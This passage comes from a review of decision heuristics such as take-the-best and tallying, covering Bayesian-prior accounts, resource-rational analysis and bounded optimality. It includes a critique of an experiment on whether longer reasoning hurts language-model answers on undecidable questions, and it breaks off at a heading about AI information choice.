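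$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v-v)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat v]-v\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat v),$$

that is, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

Suppose the buyer wants to estimate the mechanic's accuracy, which is really .80. The buyer could use the mechanic's record in $n$ past cases. This has no bias, but its variance is $.80\times.20/n$. Or the buyer could assume that any adviser is right 70% of the time. This guess has no variance, and its squared bias is always $.10^2=.01$. The buyer could also take a weighted average of the two. The expected squared errors are:

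| Past cases | Record only | Guess only | Best weighted average | Weight on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .032 | .010 | .0076 | 24% |
| 10 | .016 | .010 | .0062 | 38% |
| 100 | .0016 | .010 | .0014 | 86% |

The buyer does better to ignore the record and use the guess when there are fewer than 16 cases, and to use the record when there are more than 16. The best weighted average of the two beats either one at every sample size, but finding the right weight requires some idea of how good the guess is.

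Multiple regression estimates a separate weight for every cue and accounts for correlations between cues, so with little data it partly fits chance patterns in the sample. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that take-the-best is less prone to this because it relies mainly on a few highly valid cues. It also uses only the order of the cues' validities, so an error in estimating one does no harm unless it changes that order.

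Small samples often fail to show which cue is more accurate. If the buyer has seen five opinions each from the mechanic (80% accurate) and the neighbour (60% accurate), the neighbour will have the better record 14% of the time, and they will tie 21% of the time.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting the methods learn from only two to ten objects in 19 of the 20 data sets. With the original numbers, take-the-best reached 74% after seeing seven objects, close to its 76% after seeing half of all objects. With five to ten objects, it was at least five percentage points ahead of the next-best method. Regression with the original numbers overtook tallying only when it had nine objects.

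Take-the-best did this well with a poor cue order. After learning from four objects, it looked up the most valid cue first only 30% of the time. Across simulation runs, its accuracy correlated at less than .2 with how close its cue order was to the true one. With two objects to learn from, its accuracy correlated at between .6 and .7 with the number of cues whose direction it had right. A cue's direction is which way it points, for example whether a city with high unemployment tends to have more or fewer homeless people.

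People often know the cues' directions without any data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked people for their intuitions about the cues in ten of the environments. In most of these, take-the-best did as well with the intuited directions as it would have after learning a cue order from half the objects.

Take-the-best loses its advantage over regression when there is more data. In the house-price data set, it predicted better than regression when both learned from 20 pairs of houses, but worse when they learned from 100.

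### Do other simple learners do as well?

Regression is only one way to use all the cues, so beating it says little about the alternatives. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, used the German cities to compare take-the-best with four general-purpose methods from psychology and computer science:

- **Nearest neighbour** finds the most similar pair of cities in memory and copies its answer.
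- **The Generalized Context Model** lets every remembered pair vote, with more weight for more similar pairs.
- **A neural network** with two hidden units learns to map the cue values to an answer.
- **C4.5** builds a decision tree, which can combine several cues on the way to an answer.

Take-the-best was the most accurate when the methods had seen few pairs of cities, and slightly behind when they had seen most or all of them. The differences were small, and Chater and colleagues concluded that the task is a poor way to tell such methods apart. They tested the methods on all 6,806 ordered pairs, including those used for learning. This gave methods that remember individual cases a growing advantage as they saw more pairs, so the lead other methods had after seeing most pairs is weak evidence about how they would handle new cities. The lead take-the-best had after few pairs is less open to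 this objection.

Even with little data, take-the-best doesn't always predict best. Chater and colleagues mention simulations of the same task by Persson and Juslin in which two other methods predicted better from small samples. One judges new cases by comparing them with remembered examples, and the other is ridge regression, a form of regression that keeps its weights small.

Chater and colleagues also question whether reading fewer cues saves people anything. Listeners combine many cues at once when they recognise speech. If people can retrieve facts from memory in parallel, combining everything they already know about two cities may take no longer than finding the single best fact. Frugality would then matter mainly when people must take in new facts one at a time, as they do in most experiments on take-the-best.

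### Heuristics as extreme priors

The success of ridge regression suggests that a method can use every cue and still avoid overfitting a small sample. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) generalized this argument in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They disputed Gigerenzer and Brighton's (2009) conclusion that people would gain nothing from complex strategies even if those strategies took no extra time or effort.

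For each past pair, let $x_i$ be 1 if cue $i$ favours the left option, −1 if it favours the right one and 0 if it doesn't discriminate, and let $y$ be 1 or −1 depending on which option really was larger. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\theta\,\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $X$ and $y$ contain all the past pairs. The first part is the error on those pairs, and the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. A Bayesian who believed beforehand that the weights were normally distributed around zero would arrive at the same weights. A larger $\theta$ corresponds to a narrower, and therefore stronger, prior.

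To derive tallying, Parpart and colleagues assume that the person knows each cue's direction. Each weight has a prior shaped like the positive half of a normal distribution with scale $\eta$. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the data have less influence, and the average of each weight approaches the average of its prior, $\eta\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $.80\,\eta$. The weights become tiny, but the ratios between them approach one. Only these ratios affect the choice, so the person ends up counting the cues in favour of each option. A very wide prior gives ordinary regression, except that no weight can have the wrong sign.

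Take-the-best needs a different construction. Parpart and colleagues give the model a separate output for each cue. The prior leaves each cue's weight on its own output alone and shrinks its weights on the other outputs, which are the weights that carry information about correlations between cues. When the prior is infinitely strong, each output depends on one cue only. For a cue with $R$ right and $W$ wrong inferences, its weight is

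$$\frac{R-W}{R+W}=2v-1.$$

The model then uses the output furthest from zero, which always comes from the most valid cue that discriminates. With accuracies of .80, .70 and .60, the mechanic, taxi driver and neighbour have weights of .60, .40 and .20. If the mechanic names one car and the others name the second, the outputs are .60, −.40 and −.20, so the model chooses the mechanic's car.

The infinitely strong prior explains why someone might disregard the correlations between cues, but not why they would rely on one reason. That reliance comes from the decision rule of following the largest output, which Parpart and colleagues took from take-the-best. If the model instead counts the signs of the outputs, the same prior gives tallying, and the buyer takes the second car.

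They tested both models on the 20 data sets from the original contest, with 10, 20 or 115 pairs to learn from and about 20 different strengths of prior:

| Model | Heuristic against regression | Where accuracy was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Known directions, tallying at one extreme | Regression was more accurate | Between the extremes in all 20 data sets |
| Learned directions, tallying at one extreme | Tallying won in 11 of 20 with small samples | Between the extremes in all 20 |
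| Learned directions, take-the-best at one extreme | Take-the-best won in 18 of 20 with small samples | Usually between the extremes |

When the model was given the cue directions, regression beat tallying even with ten training pairs. This fits Katsikopoulos and colleagues' finding that directions matter most, since much of regression's disadvantage in small samples comes from giving some cues the wrong sign.

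The peak between the extremes is the same effect as the weighted average in the buyer's estimate. Tallying ignores the evidence in the data about the weights, regression relies on it fully, and a moderate prior relies on it partly. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best solution, and that heuristics succeed because their rigid assumptions roughly match the structure of real environments.

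This result has a practical limit because the researchers found the best strength of prior by looking at accuracy on the test pairs, which a real learner can't do. A learner who chose the wrong strength could do worse than a heuristic. But the best strength in a given data set was about the same for every sample size, so someone with experience of similar problems might know roughly what it is.

A good prior also solves the buyer's problem with the neighbour. Suppose the buyer believes from wide experience that neighbours are right about 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 50 cases. After the neighbour gives nine right answers in ten, the buyer's estimate of the neighbour's accuracy is $(30+9)/(50+10)=.65$. This is still below the mechanic's .80, so the buyer can listen to the neighbour and still follow the mechanic. Good's theorem and the contest results are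 therefore compatible. Extra cues do harm when a person trusts small samples too much, and the person can fix this by trusting those samples less rather than by ignoring the cues.

A Bayesian can also learn a one-reason rule. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) assumes that, apart from random errors, the right answers come from take-the-best with an unknown cue order and unknown cue directions. With nine cues there are about 186 million combinations of order and directions, and the model uses Bayes' rule to work out how plausible each one is. On four data sets it was about as accurate as ordinary take-the-best or more accurate, and it beat logistic regression on three. Its assumption is an extremely strong prior, because it gives no probability to a world in which several cues have to be combined.

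Ignoring past data is different from leaving cues unread in a new case, and only the second saves the cost of looking them up. Tallying ignores past data about the cues' accuracy but uses every cue in a new case. Take-the-best ignores some past data too, but it also leaves cues unread in the new case. Overfitting is a reason to ignore some of the past data, but it gives little reason to leave a free cue unread once the person has a sensible weight for it. When cues are costly, the moderate priors that did best in these tests become somewhat less attractive, because a person using a model that gives every cue some weight has to look them all up.

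### Doubt about one's own evidence

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) argues that ignoring free cues can be optimal for a person who is unsure how reliable their evidence is. The argument uses active inference, a theory developed by Karl Friston and others in which an agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy. Expected free energy combines how good the outcomes are likely to be with how much the agent's beliefs will change.

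In Bogdan's model, the agent wants to know a state $s$, such as how much larger one city is than another. It is also unsure of $\tau$, the overall reliability of its evidence. Each cue $c_k$ scatters around the truth by an amount that depends on $\tau$, so reading it tells the agent something about both. Bogdan counts what the agent learns about $s$ as a benefit and what it learns about $\tau$ as a cost. The net benefit of the $k$-th cue is

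$$\Delta G(k)=I(s;c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})-I(\tau;c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the expected fall in entropy about one thing from learning another.

According to the cue-truncation theorem, if the agent is unsure enough about $\tau$, there is a number $k^*$, smaller than the number of cues, beyond which each cue has a negative net benefit. The best policy is then to read $k^*$ cues and stop, even if the rest are free. In simulations with 30 cues, $k^*$ fell from 30 to 5 as the variance of the agent's prior about $\tau$ rose from .05 to 2.

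The result depends on penalising firmer beliefs about one's own reliability. Bogdan's reason for the penalty is that each cue commits the agent more strongly to a particular view of its reliability. But learning how reliable your evidence is usually helps you decide. The car buyer who found out that the neighbour was right only 60% of the time would make better choices. Bogdan says that a Bayesian with uncertain reliability doesn't generally behave like this, and that the result would disappear if the agent maximised expected utility instead. The result is therefore not a counterexample to Good's theorem. An agent that follows Bogdan's policy loses expected payoff, by its own probabilities, whenever an unread cue could have changed its choice for the better.

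The proof also has a gap. It requires the cost of each further cue to stay above some positive level. Bogdan states that the total cost of $k$ cues grows like $\frac{k}{2}\log k$, but the paper's own formula grows like $\frac12\log k$ because its largest terms cancel. The cost per cue therefore shrinks towards zero, and the twentieth cue costs about half as much as the tenth. A stopping point can still exist, as it does in the simulations, but only if the benefit of further cues shrinks faster than their cost.

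Bogdan also analyzes a simpler model with yes/no cues, in which the agent is unsure of the prior probability $p_0$ that the left option is better. According to Bogdan, an agent that is very unsure of $p_0$ should read no cues, one that is fairly sure should read them all, and there is sometimes a narrow range in between where it should read exactly one. Reading exactly one cue was strictly optimal in 40 of 1,875 settings (about 2%). In most of these, the best cue had a validity of about .99 and the others at most .55. A few such weak cues together could not overrule the best cue, so a person who cared only about being right would gain nothing from them either.

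Even 40 settings are hard to reconcile with the definitions. The agent learns about $p_0$ from a cue only by learning which option is better, so the cue can't carry more information about $p_0$ than about the options. For example, if every value of $p_0$ is equally likely, a cue with a validity of .99 has a benefit of .64 and a cost of .18, measured with natural logarithms. Greater uncertainty about $p_0$ brings the cost closer to the benefit but never above it. Under these definitions the agent should always read every cue, so the 40 settings must come from some other feature of the calculation.

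### Exact agreement with take-the-best

In a separate theorem, Bogdan proves that the agent always makes the same choices as take-the-best if every cue discriminates and the cues' log odds are noncompensatory, meaning that each is larger than the sum of all later ones. Bogdan calls this noncompensatory condition Descending Dominance.

When the condition holds, Martignon and Hoffrage's theorem implies that someone who reads all the cues and adds up their log odds also makes the same choices. The agreement therefore holds whether the agent stops after one cue, after five or not at all, and it doesn't support the idea that doubt about reliability makes people stop. Bogdan notes that the condition doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty about $\tau$.

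The stopping rules also differ. Bogdan's agent decides how many cues to read based on what it expects them to show. A person using take-the-best stops as soon as a cue discriminates between the two options, which may be the first cue for one pair of cities and the eighth for another.

Bogdan clearly distinguishes doubt about the evidence from cost as an explanation for frugality. Making lookups easier should make people less frugal if they are saving effort, but should change nothing if they doubt their evidence. In Newell and Shanks's stock-market game, many people who relied on one cue when they had to buy it weighed several when the cues were free and in view, as a cost account predicts. But participants in that version knew how the cues ranked, and chance played no part, so they may have had little doubt about their evidence. Nobody seems to have varied both the cost of cues and people's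 doubt about them in one experiment.

### The language-model experiment

Bogdan tested the theory on language models, treating each step of written reasoning as a cue. If the theory is right, longer reasoning should make answers worse on questions where a model can't estimate how reliable its inferences are, but not on ordinary questions.

Seven models answered 45 questions five times under each of five instructions, giving 7,875 responses. Fourteen questions were controls with definite answers, either multiplication or simple probability. The other 31 were meant to be undecidable: twenty asked for forecasts of one-off events, nine concerned invented things such as a fictional scientific instrument, and two were strategic dilemmas. All 31 offered "cannot be determined" as an option, and Bogdan counted only that option as correct.

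| Instruction | Correct on the undecidable questions |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason step by step, with no set length | 62.1% |

The raw drop from answering directly to reasoning at any length was 12.7 percentage points on the undecidable questions and 1.7 points on the controls. A statistical model that allowed for differences between questions and between language models put the drop on the undecidable questions at 17.3 points, with a 95% credible interval from 7.7 to 25.5. Bogdan had preregistered the test, and the result passed both of its thresholds, which were a probability above .95 that reasoning hurts more on the undecidable questions and an estimated drop of more than six points.

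The effect varied greatly between language models. The next table shows how much reasoning changed the log odds of a correct answer on the undecidable questions, minus the same change on the controls. A negative number supports the theory.

| Language model | Difference | Probability that it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | −2.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −2.86 | 1.00 |
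| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | −2.23 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.89 | .91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.80 | .88 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +0.52 | inconclusive |
| Phi-3.5, 3.8 billion | +0.98 | .01 |

Only the three Qwen models show a clear effect in the predicted direction, and Phi-3.5 shows the opposite. The two most capable models are versions from 2024 and 2025, so the experiment provides little evidence about current systems. In another registered check, when Bogdan let the effect of reasoning vary by question, the probability that the overall effect is negative fell to .935, just below the threshold.

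A more basic problem is what counts as correct. One strategic question in the pilot involved five firms that must each decide whether to commit money to a shared safety standard, without knowing what the others or a regulator will do. Each firm has to either commit or not, so it can't act on the answer "cannot be determined." Neither can a forecaster who has to act on the most likely outcome. The experiment therefore measures how often a model declines to choose, but it doesn't measure whether the model's choices get worse, which is what matters for a decision maker who reads too many cues.

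The controls don't rule out the possibility that reasoning simply makes models more willing to commit to a definite answer. If it did, their scores would fall on questions where declining is the only correct response and stay level on multiplication, as Bogdan found. To rule this out, the controls would have to include answerable questions that offer "cannot be determined" as a tempting wrong answer.

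The pattern across instructions doesn't fit the theory especially well either. Bogdan predicts that a short chain of reasoning helps on undecidable questions and that a long one hurts. But most of the drop came with the first few steps, and going from three steps to 15 lowered the score by only another 2.1 points. The score was lowest with the instruction that set no length, though in a pilot with one model that instruction had produced about seven steps, not 15 or more.

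### Is a reasoning step a cue?

In a cost-benefit model, thinking can count as looking up a cue, as when the chess player examines another move before choosing. Bogdan's theorem also requires that the cues be separate measurements of the same state and that the agent know their relative precision.

Written reasoning steps don't have these properties. A language model produces each step itself, from the question, its training and the steps it has already written, whereas a cue such as whether a city has a top-league football team is a fact that exists before anyone looks it up. If an early step is wrong, later steps are likely to build on it, so ten steps that support the same answer may provide little more evidence than one. The model may also invent a fact, and it has no list of steps ranked by validity from which to take the best one first.

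The apparent effect of longer reasoning also depends on what counts as a step. Bogdan ran a second analysis using the number of steps the models actually wrote instead of the number they were told to write. Longer reasoning appeared to help on the undecidable questions relative to the controls when steps were sentences (+0.42), but to hurt when steps were paragraphs (−0.39). Bogdan rightly gives these figures little weight, because a model may write more on questions that are hard for it, and prefers the comparison between instructions. That comparison can show how an instruction to reason affects the answers, but not how many cues a model has used.

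## Does an optimality model explain why a heuristic works?

A heuristic can be the best policy for a problem even if people use it for some other reason. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, follows the philosopher David Danks in holding that to explain a heuristic by its optimality, a researcher must show that people use it, that it is optimal, and that they use it because it is optimal. The Mouselab studies provide some evidence on the first two points. The third is harder to establish because a heuristic that saves clicks may also be easy to remember or teach.

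Researchers disagree about whether to look for an optimum. In resource-rational analysis, researchers specify an environment and a set of costs, derive the best heuristic, and compare it with what people do. Gigerenzer and his co-authors instead study ecological rationality, which is how well a heuristic fits the environment in which people use it. According to Wang and colleagues, this involves starting with a heuristic, testing it against at least one rival in several environments, and looking for features of those environments that explain the result. For take-the-best, these features include noncompensatory weights and dominance. This kind of explanation doesn't require a cost of information or a claim that the heuristic is the best one possible.

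### Resource-rational heuristics

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a single decision as

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\mid s_0,h,E,B\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\mid s_0,h,E,B\big]\Big\}.$$

- $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that the person's brain, $B$, can carry out.
- $s_0$ is the starting point, meaning what the person has observed about the situation and already believes.
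- $E$ is the environment, which affects how likely each result is.
- $u(\text{result})$ is how good the resulting decision or judgement is for the person.
- $t_h$ is the time the heuristic takes, and $\rho$ stands for the mental resources it ties up, such as working memory.
- $\lambda$ is what those resources would be worth, per unit of time, if the person used them for something else.

The formula compares whole heuristics and penalizes each one for the thinking it requires as well as the information it uses. Lieder and Griffiths contrast this with Stigler's theory of search, which includes the cost of visiting shops but not the effort of thinking about what they offer.

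A one-reason decision can therefore be resource-rational even when cues are free. Suppose the car buyer's mechanic, taxi driver and neighbour are right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time and charge nothing. Following the majority gives the right car in 84.5% of cases, compared with 80% for following the mechanic. If the extra effort of comparing three opinions offsets .05 of the payoff, the majority rule is worth .795 and the mechanic's opinion alone is worth .80, so the buyer does better to ask only the mechanic.

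### Objections to optimisation under constraints

Theories of this kind are a form of optimisation under constraints. Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and Thorsten Pachur object that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added" (quoted in Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*). A person who reads all nine city cues only has to add up nine weights, but to stop at the best point, they would need to know the value of continuing from any of 262,144 belief states. Following the theory literally would therefore take more thinking than reading every cue, even though the theory treats the effort of thinking as a drawback.

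Even unlimited computing power wouldn't solve the problem if nobody knew the probabilities. Wang and colleagues describe heuristics as tools for uncertainty, where people can't calculate the risks. One of their examples is Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", a tallying rule for predicting US presidential elections from 13 true/false questions about matters such as economic growth and scandals. If at least eight answers favour the party in power, the rule predicts that it will win. Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the rule had correctly predicted the winner in nine of ten elections.

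To work out when to stop asking these questions, a forecaster would need the probability of each answer given the earlier ones, and the probability of victory given any set of answers. Thirteen questions have 8,192 possible sets of answers, and ten elections are too few to estimate all those probabilities. The forecaster could simplify by assuming that the answers are independent. But the resulting policy would be optimal only under that assumption, and in practice it might do worse than a rule that is less sensitive to estimation errors.

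Another objection is that such a model can predict decisions without correctly describing how people make them. Wang and colleagues want process models, which specify each step from the information to the decision so that researchers can test it. They contrast these with "as-if" models, which are meant only to predict the decision. For example, the computed policy in the Mouselab study could predict people's clicks fairly well and still be wrong about how they decide, because people seem to choose a strategy before the first click.

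### Who has to find the best heuristic?

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve the equation themselves. They believe that people have already acquired good heuristics for most decisions through evolution, childhood development and learning, and only have to carry one out. In Rieskamp and Otto's theory of strategy learning, for example, people come to favour profitable strategies without calculating any costs.

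This answers the objection about computing, but the explanation now depends on the person's history. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply when people are still adapting to a new environment, or when a situation is rare and has no serious consequences. They add that if many heuristics do almost equally well, adaptation may not lead to the best one. In the experiment by Gabaix and colleagues, students lost a few cents by inspecting the wrong project first, which would probably teach them very little.

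In a commentary on the article, the philosopher Armin Schulz asks why evolution would have produced creatures that balance accuracy and effort almost optimally, rather than ones that satisfice and never come close to the optimum. He suggests that efficient thinking saves energy in running the nervous system, but thinks the theory needs a detailed account of such biological benefits and drawbacks, without which the claim that evolution found this balance is an assumption.

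To deal with unknown probabilities, Lieder and Griffiths change the definition. The best heuristic is now the one with the highest expected value, after costs, averaged over all the environments that fit the available information $i$:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\mid i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\mid s_0,h,E,B\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}\mid s_0,h,E,B\big]\Big\}.$$

Suppose the car buyer doesn't know whether the taxi driver and the neighbour err independently. If they do, overruling the mechanic when both disagree raises the buyer's accuracy by .045. If they read the same magazine and are both wrong 15% of the time, it adds nothing. A buyer who thinks these two environments equally likely can expect to gain .0225 from an average of 1.35 further opinions. The buyer should therefore ask someone besides the mechanic only if an opinion costs less than 1/60, half the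 limit for a buyer who is sure the errors are independent.

The buyer still needs a probability for each environment, so a critic can raise the same objection about those probabilities. If the buyer has no idea how likely the shared magazine is, they can't use the formula. Someone who tries both rules on many past purchases can do without that probability, but only if the past purchases resemble the next one.

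### Deciding how long to decide

Weighing the cost of another cue takes time, so a person might first consider whether the weighing is worthwhile. That question takes time too, and so on. The regress problem is that a theory in which every decision must be worth the effort of making it seems to require infinitely many decisions.

Stuart Russell's answer is bounded optimality, which he developed with Devika Subramanian in the 1990s for designing computer programs. As Lieder and Griffiths explain it, a program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if it does at least as well as any other program that the machine could run. Their version for people is

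$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in M_B}\mathbb{E}\big[u(l_T)\mid m,E\big],$$

where $M_B$ contains every way of thinking that the brain could implement, and $l_T$ is the history of the world over the person's whole life. The formula has no separate term for the cost of thinking. The world keeps changing while a person thinks, so a slow method already lowers the value of the history that follows.

The comparison covers everything the program does, including any time it spends deciding what to think about. No part of the program has to justify itself before it runs, so there is no regress. Suppose the car buyer can follow one of three programs, and that calculating whether further opinions are worth their price costs $k$ per purchase. With accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, the average payoffs after costs are:

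| Program | Every opinion costs .02 | Opinions cost .02 on half of purchases and .10 on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask only the mechanic | .780 | .740 |
| Always ask the mechanic and the taxi driver, and the neighbour if they disagree | **.798** | .704 |
| Calculate the best policy before each purchase | .798 − $k$ | **.749 − $k$** |

When the price never changes, the calculation is wasted because it gives the same answer every time. When the price varies, the calculation is worthwhile if it costs less than .009. If it costs more, the buyer should always ask only the mechanic, even though this is the wrong policy for half of all purchases. A bounded-optimal program can therefore make individual decisions that look careless.

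Somebody or something still has to find the program. For a machine, a designer can do this beforehand. For people, Lieder and Griffiths again rely on evolution and learning, and they accept that a person may need heuristics for choosing heuristics. Gigerenzer's theory also leaves open how a person selects a heuristic from their toolbox. According to Rich and colleagues, defenders of either theory can fill this gap by proposing another simple rule.

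### Evolution and learning face hard problems too

Rich and colleagues argue that the problem is no easier for evolution to solve. In their analysis, evolution has to produce a mind that copes well with the situations its owner will face. They prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that solving it takes an astronomical amount of computation in all but very small cases. The result holds for minds that make the best use of limited resources, minds with a toolbox of heuristics, and minds made up entirely of specialised modules.

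Gigerenzer's theory therefore gains no advantage here by aiming for "good enough" instead of the optimum. Rich and colleagues also find that a classical decision maker, one that always maximises expected utility, would be tractable to evolve but would then face intractable calculations whenever it had to act.

Hardness results of this kind, like those for ordering cues, apply to the general problem, and a particular species may have faced an easy version. Evolution could therefore still have produced good heuristics, but a theorist who credits it with a solution has to explain what made the problem manageable.

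Todd and Dieckmann's simulated learners soon found a decent cue order for the German cities, though not the best one. This is some evidence that learning produces useful heuristics, but not that it produces optimal ones.

Some theorists reply that intractability doesn't matter, because people only behave as if they made the optimal calculation. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2018) examines the five most sensible readings of this reply and concludes that none avoids the problem. A brain that always gave the answers to an intractable calculation would be solving an intractable problem, whatever method it used.

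Saying that people use heuristics to compute the optimum doesn't help either. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) call such explanations dysfunctional. If a heuristic sometimes misses the optimum, a person who uses it is computing something else, and the theorist should revise the account of what people compute. Resource-rational analysis can avoid this problem if it claims only that people carry out a certain heuristic, but not if the theorist also describes them as solving the original problem exactly.

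Isaac Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, points out that for many common problems of statistical inference, even computing an approximate answer to a fixed accuracy is intractable in general. In some cases, a heuristic that doesn't imitate Bayesian reasoning does better than approximate Bayesian reasoning with the same resources. Davis also argues that justifying a pattern of behaviour doesn't explain how people came to have it. A full explanation would describe how people form a mental representation of a problem as well as how they reason about it.

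### Can a cost function justify any behaviour?

A theorist who can choose the costs freely can make any heuristic optimal. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the theorist can assume that the chosen heuristic costs nothing to use and that every other heuristic costs 2. The chosen heuristic then has the highest value after costs, however foolish it is. We therefore learn nothing about a heuristic from the fact that it is optimal under some set of costs.

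Several commentators thought resource-rational analysis comes too close to this. In the last step of the procedure, researchers revise their assumptions about people's limits if a model fits badly, and then try again. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objects that in most experiments it isn't hard to find assumptions that make behaviour look nearly rational. Rahnev wants claims about human rationality to rest on models whose parameters researchers fix in advance, and says that very few papers meet this standard.

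A commentary by Adam Sanborn and colleagues discusses a real case, in which people misjudge the probability of combined events, such as two things both happening. There are at least three explanations. People may average the separate probabilities, which is more accurate than the correct rule when their estimates are noisy. They may represent probabilities as quantum theory does, which saves representational resources. Or they may imagine only a few examples, which saves time. Each explanation has its own resource-rational justification, so we can't choose between them by assuming that people use their resources well.

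As a remedy, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs propose expressing every limit as a capacity to transmit information. Lieder and Griffiths reply that some limits concern how much computation a person can do, and that a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory. They are probably right, but each extra type of limit makes it easier to fit a model to any result.

Modellers can adjust other parts of an optimality model besides its costs. In an experiment that Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe, people lifted a 250-gram box by itself, then together with two 30-gram boxes, and reported that the single box was heavier than all three. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that, to judge weight, people estimate volume and density separately, pull each estimate towards what is usual, and multiply the two.

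Whether this produces the illusion depends on how far people move their estimates of volume and density towards the usual values. Suppose the usual values lie midway between those of the single box and the stack. If people move both estimates halfway, they should judge the single box to weigh 320 grams and the stack 350, so there is no illusion. If they move their volume estimate 80% of the way and their density estimate 20%, the judgements are 424 and 260 grams, and the illusion is very strong. The explanation can be tested only once someone measures how uncertain people are about volume and density.

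### What would constrain the costs

An optimality model can be tested if its cost function has few free parameters. Suppose a researcher sees the car buyer ask only the mechanic and assumes that every opinion costs this buyer the same amount. Under the model, that amount must be between 1/30 and .30 of the value of choosing the right car. If the stakes rise tenfold and the cost of an opinion stays the same, the cost is at most .03 of that value, so the buyer should also consult the taxi driver. If the stakes instead fall to a tenth of their original level, the cost is at least a third of that value, so the buyer should guess. A buyer who asks only the mechanic at all three levels of stakes would refute the model.

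That buyer might instead have a fixed limit, such as one opinion per purchase. In their commentary, Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford distinguish models with a fixed limit from models in which a person can use more of a resource at an increasing cost. They note that the two kinds of model predict different responses to a changed environment. If we observed the buyer at only one level of stakes, the behaviour would fit both.

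Fudenberg and colleagues proved that costs that vary freely over time can justify any stopping rule, but some behaviour isn't optimal under any constant cost. With these accuracies, for example, a buyer should never ask only the mechanic and the taxi driver on every purchase, because the taxi driver's opinion can't change the choice unless the buyer also asks the neighbour. A theorist could make this behaviour optimal by adding a cost of feeling unsure, which a second opinion reduces, but that is a new hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

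Researchers can also set part of the cost themselves. Krueger and colleagues charged a known fee for clicking, so the number of clicks could count against their model. In the earlier Mouselab model, Lieder and colleagues had fitted the cost to the number of clicks, so that number couldn't test the model. A fee doesn't remove the problem entirely, because clicking takes effort as well as points.

When nobody can set a cost, Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring it independently, for example with tests of working memory or processing speed. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, who proposed a similar method in 2009, report in a commentary that they used independent data to calibrate the limits they assumed. They warn that a separate term for mental effort gives theorists more freedom unless it comes with a theory of effort. When a researcher must estimate a cost from behaviour, Lieder and Griffiths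 say the model should be judged by how well it predicts phenomena it was not designed to capture.

Even when the cost has been measured, a modeler must still choose the environment. The commentators Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus doubt that people who die taking selfies, or parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord, are making the best use of any resource. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a mind can be optimal on average and still fail in particular cases, and that human memory may suit the environments of our ancestors better than modern life. The point about averages is correct, as the car buyer's programs show. But as Rahnev notes, nobody can describe all the environments that a person and their ancestors have faced, so a claim about the average over them is nearly untestable.

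### The optimum as a benchmark

A researcher can use an optimal policy without believing that people follow it. In their response to the commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths say they are not arguing that people are rational, and agree with Rahnev that even a successful model wouldn't prove it. They describe assuming optimality as a way to search through the endless possible accounts of how people think. But in their article they also propose redefining a cognitive bias as a departure from resource rationality. The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks why anyone ought to meet that standard, and how large a departure must be to count as an error. Applying the standard to a real person also requires knowing that person's costs.

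Fleig-Goldstein defends a further use of optimality models, in which the mismatches between model and behaviour are the evidence. It follows the example of research on gravity after Newton. Astronomers calculated how a planet would move under known forces, compared the result with observation, and looked for a physical source of any difference. Adding that source to the theory revealed smaller differences. Similarly, a psychologist can compute the best policy under the known limits, look for a further limit that accounts for how human behaviour differs from it, and repeat.

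The history of astronomy also shows why each proposed source needs separate confirmation. Astronomers predicted another planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and they found Neptune. They explained irregularities in Mercury's motion the same way, but the planet they predicted, Vulcan, doesn't exist.

Krueger and colleagues proposed that effort could account for how little people clicked in Mouselab, if each click took effort worth 2.1 points on top of the fee. If the first click is worth 9 points, people should then choose without clicking once the fee exceeds 6.9. Doubling the payoffs doubles the value of the click but not the effort, so the limit should rise to 15.9, slightly more than double. A researcher could also measure the effort directly, by finding out how much people must be paid to click on cells that tell them nothing useful.

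## How do AI systems choose which information and reasoning to pay for?

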